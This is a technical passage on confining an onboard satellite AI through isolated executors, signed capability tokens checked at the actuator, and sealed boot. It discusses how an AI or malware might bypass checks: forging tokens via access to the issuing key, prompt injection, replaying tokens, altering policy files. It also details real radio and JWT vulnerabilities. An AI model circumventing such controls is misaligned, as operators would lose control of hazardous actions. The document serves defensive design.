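Choosing a different framework would not remove the need for an executor. Vanlyssel and colleagues checked cFS and four other open-source frameworks for five weaknesses: weak isolation, no authenticated record of who acted, no mandatory authorisation, no protected audit log, and incomplete recovery to a trusted state. Across the 25 combinations of framework and weakness, they marked the weakness as present in 22 and partly mitigated in three. All five frameworks lacked mandatory authorisation.

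Developers using F Prime, the NASA framework that flew on the Mars helicopter, usually fix the connections between components when they build the software, so an engineer can list the intended paths from the design. But components in one deployment typically share a process and its memory, so malicious code does not have to follow those paths.

KubOS earned a "partial" for isolation because it runs its services and applications as separate Linux processes. It earned a "partial" for recovery because it can restore an earlier system image, although files in its user-data area survive the restore. Its services receive requests in a web query format that does not preserve the identity of the requesting process, so a thruster service built this way would have the same trouble telling callers apart as the cFS thruster program.

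ESA's NanoSat MO Framework also separates applications into processes and can run them under different user accounts, but it does not require developers to confine the applications. CORDET-C2, which flew on the CHEOPS space telescope, is closer to cFS because components within an application share one execution environment.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the cFS experiments because the researchers ran no attacks on the other four frameworks, relying instead on documentation and selected source code. They could therefore have marked a poorly documented protection as missing in their table.

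### Radios that trust everything behind them

Jero, Furgala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing the Satellite Software Stack* that satellite designers have historically concentrated on encrypting the radio link. That approach relies on the radio to keep attackers out and trusts everything behind it. Planta and colleagues tested the radio's protection by taking apart three commercially available modules: the AX100, Endurosat's UHF II and the open-source SatNOGS-COMMS.

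None of the three radios required authentication for management commands that arrived from inside the satellite, so a compromised payload could reconfigure the radio without a key. The researchers showed that another device on the internal bus could install unsigned firmware on the UHF II. On the AX100, an attacker who got one authenticated command accepted could use it to switch off authentication for all later commands.

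The flaw that gave the study its name is in the ground equipment. GomSpace sells the same module for satellites and ground stations, and both versions answer the same commands by radio. An attacker who imitates the satellite can ask the ground station for the key that signs commands, and the station sends it. The researchers confirmed the flaw on the equipment but did not test it on any mission. They inferred from public recordings of satellite beacons that 28 of 64 active missions were plausibly vulnerable. This count depends on assumptions about firmware versions and ground equipment, but they consider it a lower bound because they left out missions whose encrypted or compressed beacons hid the evidence.

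A stolen radio key would be less dangerous if the thruster controller required separate proof that a command was authorised. Planta and colleagues recommend checking the signature at the device that acts on a command, rather than at one that only forwards it. Their example is a thruster command that is valid only once or within a set period, so that malware elsewhere on the satellite could not pose as the command computer and start a manoeuvre. This is in effect a capability token with the executor at the actuator. They did not build the design, so their findings support the need for it but do not show how well it would work.

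### Isolating the executor, and what it costs

Moving the check downstream helps little if other programs can alter the checker's memory or stop it. The simplest remedy is to run programs as separate processes, each with its own memory. The operating system must also allow only the executor to open the thruster device, or another process can bypass the executor.

Switching between separate processes takes longer than switching between threads that share memory. Furgala (2025), in *Porting NASA core Flight System to Magnetite on seL4*, measured averages of 4,816 processor cycles for processes and 1,060 for threads on a real-time version of Linux. At 100 MHz, a modest speed chosen for illustration, a process switch takes about 48 microseconds. The larger worry with Linux is its size, because a flaw anywhere in the kernel could undo the separation between processes.

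The seL4 microkernel addresses that worry. A microkernel does only the work that an operating system cannot safely leave to ordinary programs, and seL4 is small enough that its developers have proved mathematically that the code matches its specification. Heiser (2026) explains in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety* that programs on seL4 cannot communicate unless the designer has explicitly authorised it. A designer can therefore give the executor the only connection to the thruster driver.

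The permission that seL4 uses for this is also called a capability, but it differs from a capability token. An operating-system capability is an entry in the kernel's tables that lets a process use a particular object, such as a communication channel. The process cannot forge it because it cannot write to those tables, so the kernel needs no cryptography to check it. It has no meaning on another computer, and it normally covers the whole channel, so a process with the right to send to the thruster driver can send "four seconds" or "forty seconds". A capability token can be sent over a bus or a radio link and can cover one exact command. The two work well together because the kernel ensures that only the executor can reach the driver, and the executor uses the token to decide which commands to pass.

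Furgala, Jero and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2026 that they had run cFS on seL4. The work took more than a year and required many additional operating-system services. cFS relies on about 100 functions from the system beneath it, and it starts, stops and replaces applications during flight, whereas much of the earlier work on seL4 assumed that a system's resources stay fixed. In their first attempt, the team had to hard-code which applications ran. They eventually used Magnetite, an operating system they had built on seL4.

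Magnetite's timings were mixed compared with Linux's in Furgala's 2022 measurements. It switched processes in about 498 cycles, roughly a tenth of the Linux figure. A lock stops two threads from using the same data at once, and taking a free one took 6,301 cycles, against 217 on Linux. Messages over a channel averaged about 18,400 cycles, against 9,400 to 11,500 on Linux, but the slowest took about 20,300, against 71,169 on Linux. Thummala, Rice and Falco stress in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* that flight software needs bounded latency, so a much better worst case may justify a slower average.

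The port does not by itself put a barrier between the thruster program and the camera program. Furgala describes cFS as one address space with many threads. Moving that whole space onto a stronger kernel protects the kernel from the applications, but it does not protect the applications from one another, so someone still has to divide cFS into parts.

SwRI, the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, tried this in a project that ended in January 2026. Its engineers split a cFS-based system into separate virtual machines on seL4, following the data flows for navigation, command handling and payload work. They reported lower processor use and minimal effect on latency, but higher memory use, because each virtual machine runs its own copy of Linux. The project also aimed to authenticate every message, but SwRI's published results include no figures for the overhead. An AI in the payload virtual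 machine could not access the memory of an executor in a different one, but programs in the same virtual machine would still share memory.

A mission that cannot divide all its software at once can move it in stages. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and AFRL have built Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software, a platform inspired by cFS that runs on Magnetite. *Holding the High Ground* (Skowyra, Mergendahl and Khazan, 2023) described a prototype and its successful evaluation against an existing US Space Force mission. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) outlined a way to run a satellite's old software in a virtual machine on this platform and move applications out one by one. For a token system, the thruster program should move first, together with the executor. The virtual machine must lose its access to the thruster at the same time, or the old software could still reach the thruster without passing the check.

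CHERI, a set of processor extensions from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts the barrier in the processor. Software normally finds data through pointers, which are plain memory addresses. Malicious code can often change a pointer to reach memory that belongs to another program. A CHERI pointer also carries limits on which memory it covers and how a program may use that memory. The processor keeps a hidden tag with each valid pointer and clears the tag if software tampers with the pointer. A program can narrow the limits on a pointer it holds but cannot widen them.

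CHERI suits a framework like cFS because it can separate programs within a single address space. It requires a processor with the CHERI extensions, recompiled software and some code changes, and pointers take up about twice as much memory. It doesn't control messages on the software bus, so a camera program confined to its own memory could still publish a thruster command unless the developers restrict which programs may publish or the receiver checks a token.

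Running the executor on its own processor separates it most clearly from the flight computer. The two then share only data lines, not memory or an operating system, so a compromised program on the flight computer can send bad commands but cannot rewrite the checker. This protection holds only if the executor's debug port and update path are closed to the rest of the satellite. This design adds a device to power, shield and test, and if that device fails, it may block a burn the satellite needs to avoid a collision. A backup executor solves that problem, provided it checks tokens as strictly as the main one.

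### Comparing three positions for the check

| Position | Paths covered | Added hardware | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the AI | Only requests the AI makes through its normal interface | None | Delays the AI's requests only |
| On the software bus | All messages on that bus, including those from stored sequences and fault responses, but not direct driver calls, shared wiring or packets sent straight from the radio | None, if the flight computer can isolate the checker | Delays every message it checks |
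| At the actuator controller | Every command that reaches the controller, whatever its source | A controller that can check tokens, or a small processor in front of it | Adds a delay just before the hardware acts |

For a thruster or any other device that can end the mission, the check belongs at the actuator controller. The controller receives the commands for its own device but may not have the battery forecast or the position of the Sun, so a program further upstream still has to check those conditions. If that program also issues the tokens, it can withhold one when the battery is low, and the controller will reject any command without a token. The controller should keep the running total of burns, because every commanded burn passes through it.

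For less hazardous equipment, a check on the software bus may be enough if the equipment has no other connection. A check beside the AI is useful for catching honest mistakes, because it can return an error that lets the model correct itself. The drone server's checks added little delay on ground hardware, but there seem to be no published timings for token checks on a flight processor, so a project would have to measure its own.

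Timing matters most when commands come in a steady stream. McAmis and colleagues ran a simulated attitude-control loop once per second. At that rate, giving every reaction-wheel command its own token would require 86,400 tokens a day. A designer could instead issue one token for a ten-minute turn, with limits on wheel speed and torque. The controller would verify the token once and then compare each command with the limits, which takes very little computing. The AI would have more freedom during those ten minutes, so this approach suits wheels better than thrusters.

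A check at the actuator is hard to add in practice, mainly because missions buy many of their actuators ready-made. Sensors and actuators contain their own microprocessors, and McAmis and colleagues note that the software on them is often proprietary and that mission designers treat it as a black box. The buyer may be unable to add a token check or to confirm that the existing software isn't malicious. A small processor between the data bus and the actuator can do the token check without the supplier's help, as long as no other wire reaches the actuator, but it cannot stop a malicious actuator from moving on its own.

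False sensor data can undermine the check wherever it is placed. McAmis and colleagues simulated a satellite with three star trackers, which work out its orientation from images of the stars, and made one of them malicious. False data that stayed within the limit checker's thresholds could still ruin the mission, and combining data from all three trackers did not reliably prevent this. An executor that limits how close to the Sun the telescope may point would rely on the same measurements. A separate Sun sensor wired directly to the executor would give it a reading that neither the AI nor the star trackers can alter.

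The designers have to settle this early because, as Thummala and colleagues point out, the placement of security hardware is largely fixed at launch, and operators can later change keys or software only within what that hardware allows. If a team puts the check beside the AI, it can improve the check's rules from the ground for years but cannot add a processor in front of the thruster.

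## Writing, issuing and checking a capability token

With the executor in the right place, the designers still have to decide what a token contains, who makes it and how the executor checks it.

### How capabilities became tokens

Operating-system designers developed capabilities in the 1960s to control what programs could do on a shared computer. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) defined basic operations for a computer that runs several programs at once, including ways to isolate computations and let users share parts of memory. The version published in 1966 introduced the word "capability", according to the history *Early Capability Architectures*. In a capability system, a program can use a file or a region of memory only if it holds a capability for it. To let another program use that object on its behalf, it passes that program the capability.

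In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true" story about what can go wrong without capability tokens. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, where the compiler let each user choose a file for debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe the attack. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to, so a user who chose that file for debugging output could make the compiler overwrite the billing records. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

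The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and nothing in the request showed which applied. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because no user had one for the billing file. A thruster program that fires the thrusters at the request of any program on the software bus can be misused in the same way.

Tokens that travel outside the operating system need cryptographic protection. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can also narrow without contacting the issuer. The issuer makes the first tag with its secret key *K*, and anyone who adds a condition uses the latest tag as the key for the next one:

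*t*₀ = MAC(*K*, token number)

*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "thruster 2 only")

*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "at most 50 seconds")

The holder passes on the token number, the conditions and the last tag, *t*₂. The recipient can add another condition but can't remove the 50-second limit, because that would require *t*₁, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from *t*₂ to *t*₁. The executor has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the tag it receives.

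### The fields, for one burn

The invented satellite's policy lets the AI make single burns of up to 0.5 m/s. For a burn of that size, its 1-newton thruster must fire for

*t* = *m* Δ*v* / *F* = (100 kg × 0.5 m/s) / 1 N = 50 s

This ignores the propellant the satellite loses during the burn, typically a few tens of grams, which changes the answer by less than 0.1%.

The AI proposes the burn. A separate onboard policy computer, which holds the issuing key, compares the proposal with the policy and makes this token:

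| Field | Purpose | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Shows which key the executor should use for the check | Policy computer, key 3 |
| Holder | Identifies the program that may present the token | The AI's manoeuvre planner |
| Device | Ties the token to one executor | Thruster 2 on this satellite |
| Action | Ties it to one operation | Open valve |
| Argument digest | Ties it to the exact command | Hash of "thruster 2, open valve, 50 s" |
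| Limits | Set bounds that the executor checks itself | At most 0.5 m/s, counted towards the 30-day cap |
| Expiry or counter | Stops late use | Start between 14:00 and 14:10 |
| Single-use number | Stops repeated use | 4182 |
| Signature | Protects all the other fields | Made with the policy computer's private key |

The digest works only if the issuer and the executor write the command in the same form. "50 s", "50.0 s" and "50,000 ms" describe the same burn time but have different hashes. One remedy is to convert every value to standard units and sort the parameters by name before hashing. A spacecraft project can avoid most of this work by hashing the binary command that the thruster driver will receive.

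The limits in a token protect against a mistake by the issuer, even when a digest already fixes the duration at 50 seconds. They matter more when the issuer can't know the exact command. If ground controllers sign a token on Monday for a burn that the AI will plan on Wednesday, they have to leave out the digest and rely on the limits. The executor would still refuse a burn of 500 seconds, which would change the velocity by 5 m/s, but it would accept one that another program had shortened from 50 seconds to 40.

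The holder field helps only if the executor can verify who is presenting the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual method. The executor sends a random value, and the holder proves its identity by signing it with its private key. In a framework such as cFS, where programs share memory, a hostile program might read this key as well as the token. Even then, the digest and the single-use number let it cause only the burn that the issuer approved, and only once.

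But the thief could trigger the burn too early. At an altitude of 550 km, the satellite travels about 4,500 km in the ten minutes that this token allows, and a burn at the wrong point would put it in a different orbit from the one planned. For a burn that depends on timing, the planner should include the start time in the command so that the digest covers it.

### What four designs put in their tokens

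*RF Enable Is Not Transmit Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes tokens for satellite radio transmissions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one inventor submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. Das also mentions pending patent applications on some of the concepts, which a project should look into before building on the design.

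A scheduler or an AI can compute a transmission under this proposal, but the component that switches on the power amplifier needs a token for that satellite, beam, frequency band and power class. The token also carries an "overflight epoch", a number that changes when the satellite enters a new regulatory area or mission phase. A token made for one country's airspace therefore fails over the next country. The draft's sample token expires after eight seconds, and its example transmission lasts five milliseconds. The invented satellite, which may transmit only over listed ground stations, could use an epoch the same way, provided the AI cannot alter the position estimate that determines it.

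*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lab Agent Protocol, designed for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments. It requires tokens only for riskier work. Routine, reversible operations need none, and an emergency stop always works. An operation that is costly or uses up an irreplaceable sample needs a fresh token or a standing permission. Hazardous operations, such as those involving lasers or high voltage, need a token signed by a human safety authority and a report from the instrument that its interlocks are in order. The token contains a single hash of the parameters, the instrument and the operation together, so an agent can't use it on a different machine. Nobody has implemented the protocol yet.

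*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a working system for language models that call software tools. Its token has 13 fields, including the agent, the session, the declared purpose, the number of permitted calls and a reference to the log entry for the decision, but none of them holds an argument digest. AgentCap checks sensitive arguments before it issues a token. For example, the recipient of a payment must come from a source that the policy trusts, such as the user's instructions. When the call reaches the tool, the gateway compares the action and the resource with the token.

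This is reasonable if, as they assume, an attacker cannot get around the software that carries the call to the tool. That assumption isn't justified on a satellite's shared bus. If another program changed 50 seconds to 500 in the command after the issuer made the token, a gateway that compared only the action and the device would let the command through. A spacecraft that uses AgentCap's token should therefore add a digest to it.

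In ARIA, dsremo ties each token to a tool, a hash of the tool's arguments, an issuer and an expiry time. A separate control gives every command an increasing sequence number and a single-use number.

| Design | Covers exact arguments? | Proof | Protection against reuse | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das | Yes | MAC in the sample code | Single use, expiry, epochs | Tests with simulated hardware |
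| AgentCap | No | Ed25519 signature | Call budget, expiry | Tests with AI agents |
| LAP | Yes | Signature of a human authority | Single use, expiry | Specification only |
| ARIA | Yes | "HMAC-Ed25519" | Expiry, with sequence and single-use numbers on the command | Unflown prototype |

### Checking four requests

Before checking anything, the executor should copy the command and the token into memory that no other program can change. Otherwise, a program could present a 50-second command for the check and replace it with a 500-second one before the valve opens.

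Suppose the executor receives the valid request at 14:02. Separately, a hostile program presents the same token with a command for 500 seconds. At 14:05, a program sends the original command and token again. In the last case, nobody has used the token, and it arrives at 14:20. The executor runs its checks in this order and stops at the first failure:

| Check | Valid request | Changed to 500 s | Second use | Expired token |
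|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signature genuine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the device and action match? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the command's hash match the digest? | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Is the burn within the limits? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Is the time within the window? | Yes | – | Yes | **No** |
| Is the number unused? | Yes | – | **No** | – |
| Result | Valve opens for 50 s | Refused | Refused | Refused |

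The executor verifies the signature first because it can't rely on any field until then. If the hostile program also replaced the digest with one that matched 500 seconds, the signature would no longer match the token, so the first check would fail.

The second use stays within the limits because two burns of 0.5 m/s total 1 m/s, below the 30-day cap of 2 m/s. Without the single-use number, a program could replay the token until the burns reached the cap.

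The executor should mark a number as used only when it accepts the command. If a refused command also used up the token, any program could cancel the AI's burn by sending an altered copy of the command first.

A token can also become unsuitable if conditions change after it is issued. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that charges the actions of AI agents against a fixed risk budget. Each token includes a hash of the data behind the decision, and the system must reassess the action if the data has changed. On a satellite, temperatures and voltages change every second, so a hash of raw readings would almost never match. The issuer could instead write a condition into the token, such as a battery charge above 50%, or include the current mission phase number.

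### Why marking and firing belong together

The last check and the valve command must form one indivisible step, or one token could produce two burns. Suppose two copies of the request arrive almost together, and the executor handles them in separate threads. The first thread finds number 4182 unused, but before it can mark it as used, the second thread also finds it unused. Both threads then mark the number and open the valve.

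Programmers prevent this with an operation that checks and changes a value in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. The first thread to run it changes "unused" to "used", and the other thread's attempt fails. Das requires the executor to use up the token, update its replay record and switch on the transmitter as one step, and a test of the sample code with simultaneous requests produced exactly one transmission. ARIA uses the same kind of operation for its resource budgets, and Chen uses it when reserving part of the risk budget, so that two agents cannot claim the same remainder.

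The running total of burns must be handled the same way. If two different tokens arrive when the 30-day total is 1.5 m/s, each burn is within the limit by itself, but together they would exceed it by bringing the total to 2.5 m/s.

These operations keep other programs from interfering, but they can't make a memory chip and a valve change state at the same instant. A reset can still occur between the two changes, so the designer has to choose which happens first.

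If the executor opens the valve before marking the token as used, a reset during the burn leaves the token unused, and a program that retries after the restart can fire the thruster again. If a fault resets the executor 49 seconds into every burn and restarting takes 11 seconds, ten burns can start within the ten-minute window, for a total of 4.9 m/s on a token for 0.5 m/s. The 30-day cap would not stop this if the executor added each burn to the total only when the burn ended.

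If the executor marks the token as used and saves that record in non-volatile memory before firing the thruster, a reset can make the satellite miss a burn but cannot make it repeat one. This order is better for a thruster because the issuer can make another token, but nobody can recover spent propellant. The thruster also needs a valve that closes automatically when it loses power.

The executor should record "started" before it opens the valve and "finished" after it closes. If the executor restarts and finds "started" without "finished", the burn may have lasted anywhere from zero to 50 seconds, so it should not retry. The policy computer or the ground can measure the satellite's actual change in velocity and issue a new token for the remainder. Das's sample code also never retries automatically after an uncertain result.

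A reset may also interrupt the executor while it is writing the record. The executor can keep two copies with checksums and treat a number as used if it can read neither copy. Das did not test a power loss during this write, which matters because spacecraft computers do reset unexpectedly.

### Clocks and counters

An expiry time works only if nobody can set back the clock used to check it. In cFS, every application can change the spacecraft's clock, so the executor should keep its own. Even that clock may restart from zero after a power loss, which would make expired tokens look current. Satellite navigation signals can restore the time, but an attacker can forge them. Das assumes a trustworthy source of time and does not deal with clock rollback.

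A counter avoids the need for a clock. The issuer numbers its tokens in order, and the executor accepts only a number higher than the last one it accepted. This takes very little memory, but the tokens must be used in order. If the executor accepts token 4183 before 4182, it will reject 4182. The executor can allow some reordering by recording which of the last 64 numbers it has accepted.

A counter also doesn't measure a token's age. If the AI receives token 4182 on Monday and nobody uses a higher number, it can still present the token on Friday, so a spacecraft usually needs a time limit too.

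In LAP, an instrument stores each used number only until that token expires, which keeps the list from growing forever. If someone then sets the clock back, the expired token looks current again, and the instrument no longer has a record of its use. A spacecraft executor can prevent this by saving the latest time it has seen and the highest number it has accepted, and never lowering either value.

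Radiation can also flip a bit in the stored counter. If the counter is at 4182 and its twenty-first bit flips, the value would rise by 1,048,576, and the executor would refuse more than a million valid tokens. Storing three copies and taking the majority value protects against a single flip.

### MACs and signatures

A MAC is smaller and usually quicker to compute than a signature, but an attacker who takes over one executor can make tokens for every other executor that shares its MAC key. If the thruster, radio and power executors share one key, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the radio's executor can also fire the thruster.

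Giving each executor a different MAC key solves most of this problem. An attacker who takes over the thruster's executor can then forge only thruster tokens, which are of little use to the attacker because the compromised executor can already open the valve. Signatures avoid the problem altogether. They also let investigators prove who authorised a burn, which a MAC can't do because the executor holds the same key and could have made the token itself.

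The table gives sizes for HMAC-SHA-256, a common MAC built from the SHA-256 hash, and two signature schemes. Ed25519 is widely used, and ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of a standard designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day forge Ed25519 signatures. The last column adds 64 bytes for the other fields, enough for a compact binary token with a 32-byte digest. The times exclude the radio link's overhead.

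| Proof | Size | Time at 9,600 bit/s | Time for the whole token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 tag | 32 bytes | 0.027 s | 0.08 s |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 0.053 s | 0.11 s |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |

In a ten-minute pass, this link could carry about 5,600 tokens with Ed25519 signatures but only about 290 with ML-DSA-44. Tokens made onboard do not use the radio link, but larger ones still add more traffic to the internal wiring. Many small satellites use a classic CAN bus, whose messages hold at most eight bytes each. An ML-DSA-44 signature would take 303 of these messages, compared with eight for Ed25519 and four for the MAC.

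Two seconds is acceptable for a weekly manoeuvre approved on the ground. A satellite with a short life can reasonably use Ed25519, since an attacker gains nothing by forging a token after the mission ends. A satellite designed to last 15 years should have room for longer signatures and a way to change the signature scheme. MACs are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, which makes them more attractive for the link between the policy computer and its executors.

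The published timings don't settle the question of speed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 79.9 microseconds to verify a token with an Ed25519 signature. Das measured a mean of 484 microseconds for a complete request with a MAC, but that time also covered validating the command, issuing the token and updating a database. Neither measurement was made on a flight processor.

ARIA's label, "HMAC-Ed25519", combines the names of two mechanisms, a MAC and a signature. It might mean that each token carries both proofs, that the code supports either, or that the developer named it loosely. Anyone who wants to reuse the code needs to find out which, because a compromised checker can forge new tokens unless every token must carry a valid signature.

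Confusing HMAC tags with Ed25519 signatures can also create a known vulnerability. ARIA's tokens use the JSON Web Token format, in which a header states how the issuer protected the token. A badly written checker uses whatever method the header names, so an attacker can write "HMAC" there and compute a tag with the Ed25519 public key as the shared secret. The checker uses the same public key, gets the same tag and accepts the forgery. An executor avoids this by assigning one method to each key and ignoring the header.

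### Who should issue tokens

Ground controllers can keep the issuing key in guarded hardware on Earth and consult orbit data and colleagues that the satellite cannot. They can issue exact tokens for burns they planned themselves. If the AI proposes a burn, they cannot issue a token for it until the next pass, which may be hours away.

On a crewed spacecraft, the crew can decide sooner. ARIA's operator console requires two signatures within five minutes, waits 30 seconds before acting, and then allows 60 seconds to reverse the action. It also requires a call sign and the most recent fault, to detect a person acting under duress. The 30-second wait is useful for a burn, but the reversal period isn't, because the crew can undo a burn only by using more propellant.

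People may also approve requests without reading them. Zhu and colleagues require the approval request to show the actual parameter values and the hazard, since nobody can judge a request from its hash alone. They recommend keeping the hazardous class rare, because people tire of constant requests.

A separate onboard policy computer can issue an exact token within a fraction of a second, even when the spacecraft is out of contact. It can only apply the policy, so it should issue tokens only within limits that people on the ground have signed. For the invented satellite, it would issue tokens for burns of up to 0.5 m/s, and people on the ground would sign tokens for anything larger.

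Tokens do not limit an AI that can reach the issuing key. The AI can write a token for 500 seconds with a matching digest, generous limits and an unused number, and the token will pass every check. Chen concedes that the risk-budget system offers no defence if a prompt injection lets an attacker make tokens directly. Only a limit stored in the executor, such as the 30-day cap, would still apply.

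If the policy computer signs whatever bytes it receives, an AI with access to that service can get any token signed without reading the key. The policy computer should therefore take the device, the action and the duration from the proposal, check them, and build the token itself. The AI also must not be able to edit the policy file, update the policy computer's software or be the sole source of the measurements that computer uses. The sealed boot chain can lock the key if someone has altered the software before start-up.

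Subramanian and Sengupta recommend keeping keys in a "wallet", a separate process that accepts only requests in a fixed format. They would also make all refusals identical, so that a model under an attacker's influence cannot learn the rules by trial and error. AgentCap instead returns the reason for a refusal, which lets the agent try an authorised alternative. Giving reasons is better on a satellite, because its burn limits need not be secret from its own AI, and a model told why a burn was refused can propose a smaller one.

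### Passing authority on and taking it back

An AI planner may want to pass part of its authority to another program, for instance by letting a camera controller take some of the images in a plan. AgentCap allows this only if the new token is no broader than the original. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must satisfy

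*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

For example, a planner with a token for ten images before 18:00 and a depth of 2 can give the camera controller a token for four images before 16:00 and a depth of 1. The controller can pass on permission for two of those images at a depth of 0, so the recipient cannot delegate further. The gateway checks every signature in the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 151 microseconds on the researchers' computer.

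The rule compares each child token with its parent but does not limit the children's total. A planner allowed ten images could give an allowance of ten to each of three programs. The executor should therefore count every image against the original token.

"No broader" can also be hard to define. Subramanian and Sengupta note that the test depends on the field of use. A budget of four is clearly narrower than a budget of ten, but permission to point the telescope 40° from the Sun for 20 minutes is neither broader nor narrower than permission to point it 50° away for an hour. Delegation also makes messages longer, and a chain of three ML-DSA-44 signatures takes about six seconds to send at 9,600 bit/s. Thruster tokens should have a delegation depth of zero, since only one program needs to request burns.

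Authority is harder to revoke than to pass on. Subramanian and Sengupta explain that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if the receiver can check it offline. A service that confirms each token's validity would solve this, and they consider the extra delay usually acceptable because network access is now so common. But a satellite is out of contact for most of the day, so its operators can't rely on a ground-based service.

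Short token lifetimes largely replace explicit revocation. Zhu and colleagues rely mostly on expiry to end access between laboratories. The eight-second token in Das's example hardly needs revoking, but a standing permission for a deep-space probe may have to last for weeks.

For longer permissions, Das includes a revocation epoch, a number stored in both the token and the checker. If the satellite is at epoch 6, the ground can send a single command that advances it to 7, and every token from epoch 6 stops working. This method needs no list of cancelled tokens, but it also cancels tokens that should have stayed valid. The executor must never let the number go down, or old tokens would become valid again.

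AgentCap can also revoke authority without a human decision. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused request or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7. After two such events the score is 0.39 and the agent loses its permission to make changes. A third brings it to 0.27, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions. On a satellite, this could stop a malfunctioning planner long before the next contact with the ground. It could also disable a sound planner if a faulty sensor caused three refusals in a row, so ground operators need a way to restore the AI's authority.

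### What link authentication leaves open

Spacecraft operators can already authenticate radio commands using standards published by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an organisation of space agencies. Das describes these standards as tying each frame, or unit of transmitted data, to a key and often to a counter. The receiver can then tell that a frame came from someone with the key and, if there is a counter, reject replayed frames.

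Neither check shows whether the spacecraft should carry out the command inside the frame. If an authorised operator types 500 seconds by mistake, the frame still authenticates. The four token designs limit authority to a particular kind of action on a particular target, and all but AgentCap also limit it to the exact arguments.

Link authentication also stops at the receiver. Commands from an onboard AI never cross the radio link at all, so it cannot limit them.

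A spacecraft that uses capability tokens still needs an authenticated link. Ground operators send new policies, keys and revocation epochs over this link, and an outsider who could forge those messages could change which tokens the executor accepts.

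## Building the sealed boot chain

Tokens are only as trustworthy as the software that issues and checks them. If someone replaced the policy computer's program in storage, the new program could issue valid tokens after the next restart. The sealed boot chain has to catch the change before the program gets the issuing key.

### From power-on to the AI

The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. SPARTA's requirements for spacecraft cover most of the start-up sequence, but they aren't evidence that any satellite meets them.

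**Root of trust.** When the processor powers on, it runs code from its boot ROM, a memory that nobody can change after manufacture. No earlier program can check this code, and SPARTA doesn't require it to be signed because it can't be modified. The boot ROM needs a public key to check everything that runs after it. SPARTA requires the customer to load that key after buying the chip, because the key belongs to the customer and not the manufacturer. It also requires the hardware to accept the key only once, because a key that someone could overwrite couldn't be trusted.

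The **boot loader** is a small program that prepares the memory and finds the operating system. The boot ROM checks the boot loader's signature before running it. With P-384, the elliptic-curve scheme that SPARTA names, a signature takes about 96 bytes.

The boot configuration file contains settings such as which software image to start and which to try if that one fails. An attacker who edits it may be able to select an old image with a known flaw, so SPARTA requires a signature check on this file too, even though it isn't a program.

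**Operating system.** SPARTA has the boot firmware check the operating system image last, after the boot loader and the configuration.

SPARTA's ordered list ends at the operating system, and a separate requirement limits programs and scripts to approved ones. A project that implemented only the ordered list could still load an altered thruster program. The operating system or the flight software framework has to check these programs before loading them, but the cFS framework does not.

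**AI.** The last stage loads the model and the files that govern it, which need the same treatment as programs.

SPARTA is inconsistent about which component does the checking. One requirement has the boot firmware validate the boot loader, the configuration and the operating system, while its general definition of secure boot has each stage verify the next. Either arrangement works if all code is checked before it runs. Checking from the boot ROM keeps more of the checking code where nobody can alter it, but a boot ROM usually can't read the file system that holds the flight software and the model, so later stages have to check those.

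SPARTA also requires "attestation at each stage of startup". The radio may not be working yet, so in practice each stage has to record evidence for the satellite to report later.

The root of trust must also be a separate computing engine that controls the cryptographic processor, so that compromised flight software can't influence the checks. Its hardware must be radiation-tolerant and impossible to reprogram. The Aerospace Corporation treats these properties as distinct: radiation tolerance keeps the hardware reliable, while immutability protects it from deliberate changes.

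Signature checks are enough for a verified boot, but to seal keys, the computer also has to measure each stage. Designers often choose either signature checks or measurement. *CARE* (2021), which presents a secure-boot design for small processors, found that very few earlier systems did both.

### How one register records the whole sequence

Software can't write a value directly into the measurement registers of a trusted platform module (TPM). According to Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, it can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

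*new register* = H(*old register* || H(*next component*))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each stage hashes the next one, extends the register, and only then lets the next stage run.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses three-digit numbers and a toy rule that multiplies the old register by 17, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. It follows the policy computer, whose flight software issues the tokens. In the last column, someone has altered the boot configuration, which changes its hash from 87 to 519.

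| Stage | Hash | Register, approved software | Register, altered configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | – | 0 | 0 |
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot configuration | 87, or 519 if altered | 17 × 412 + 87 = 7,091 → 91 | 17 × 412 + 519 = 7,523 → 523 |
| Operating system | 655 | 17 × 91 + 655 = 2,202 → 202 | 17 × 523 + 655 = 9,546 → 546 |
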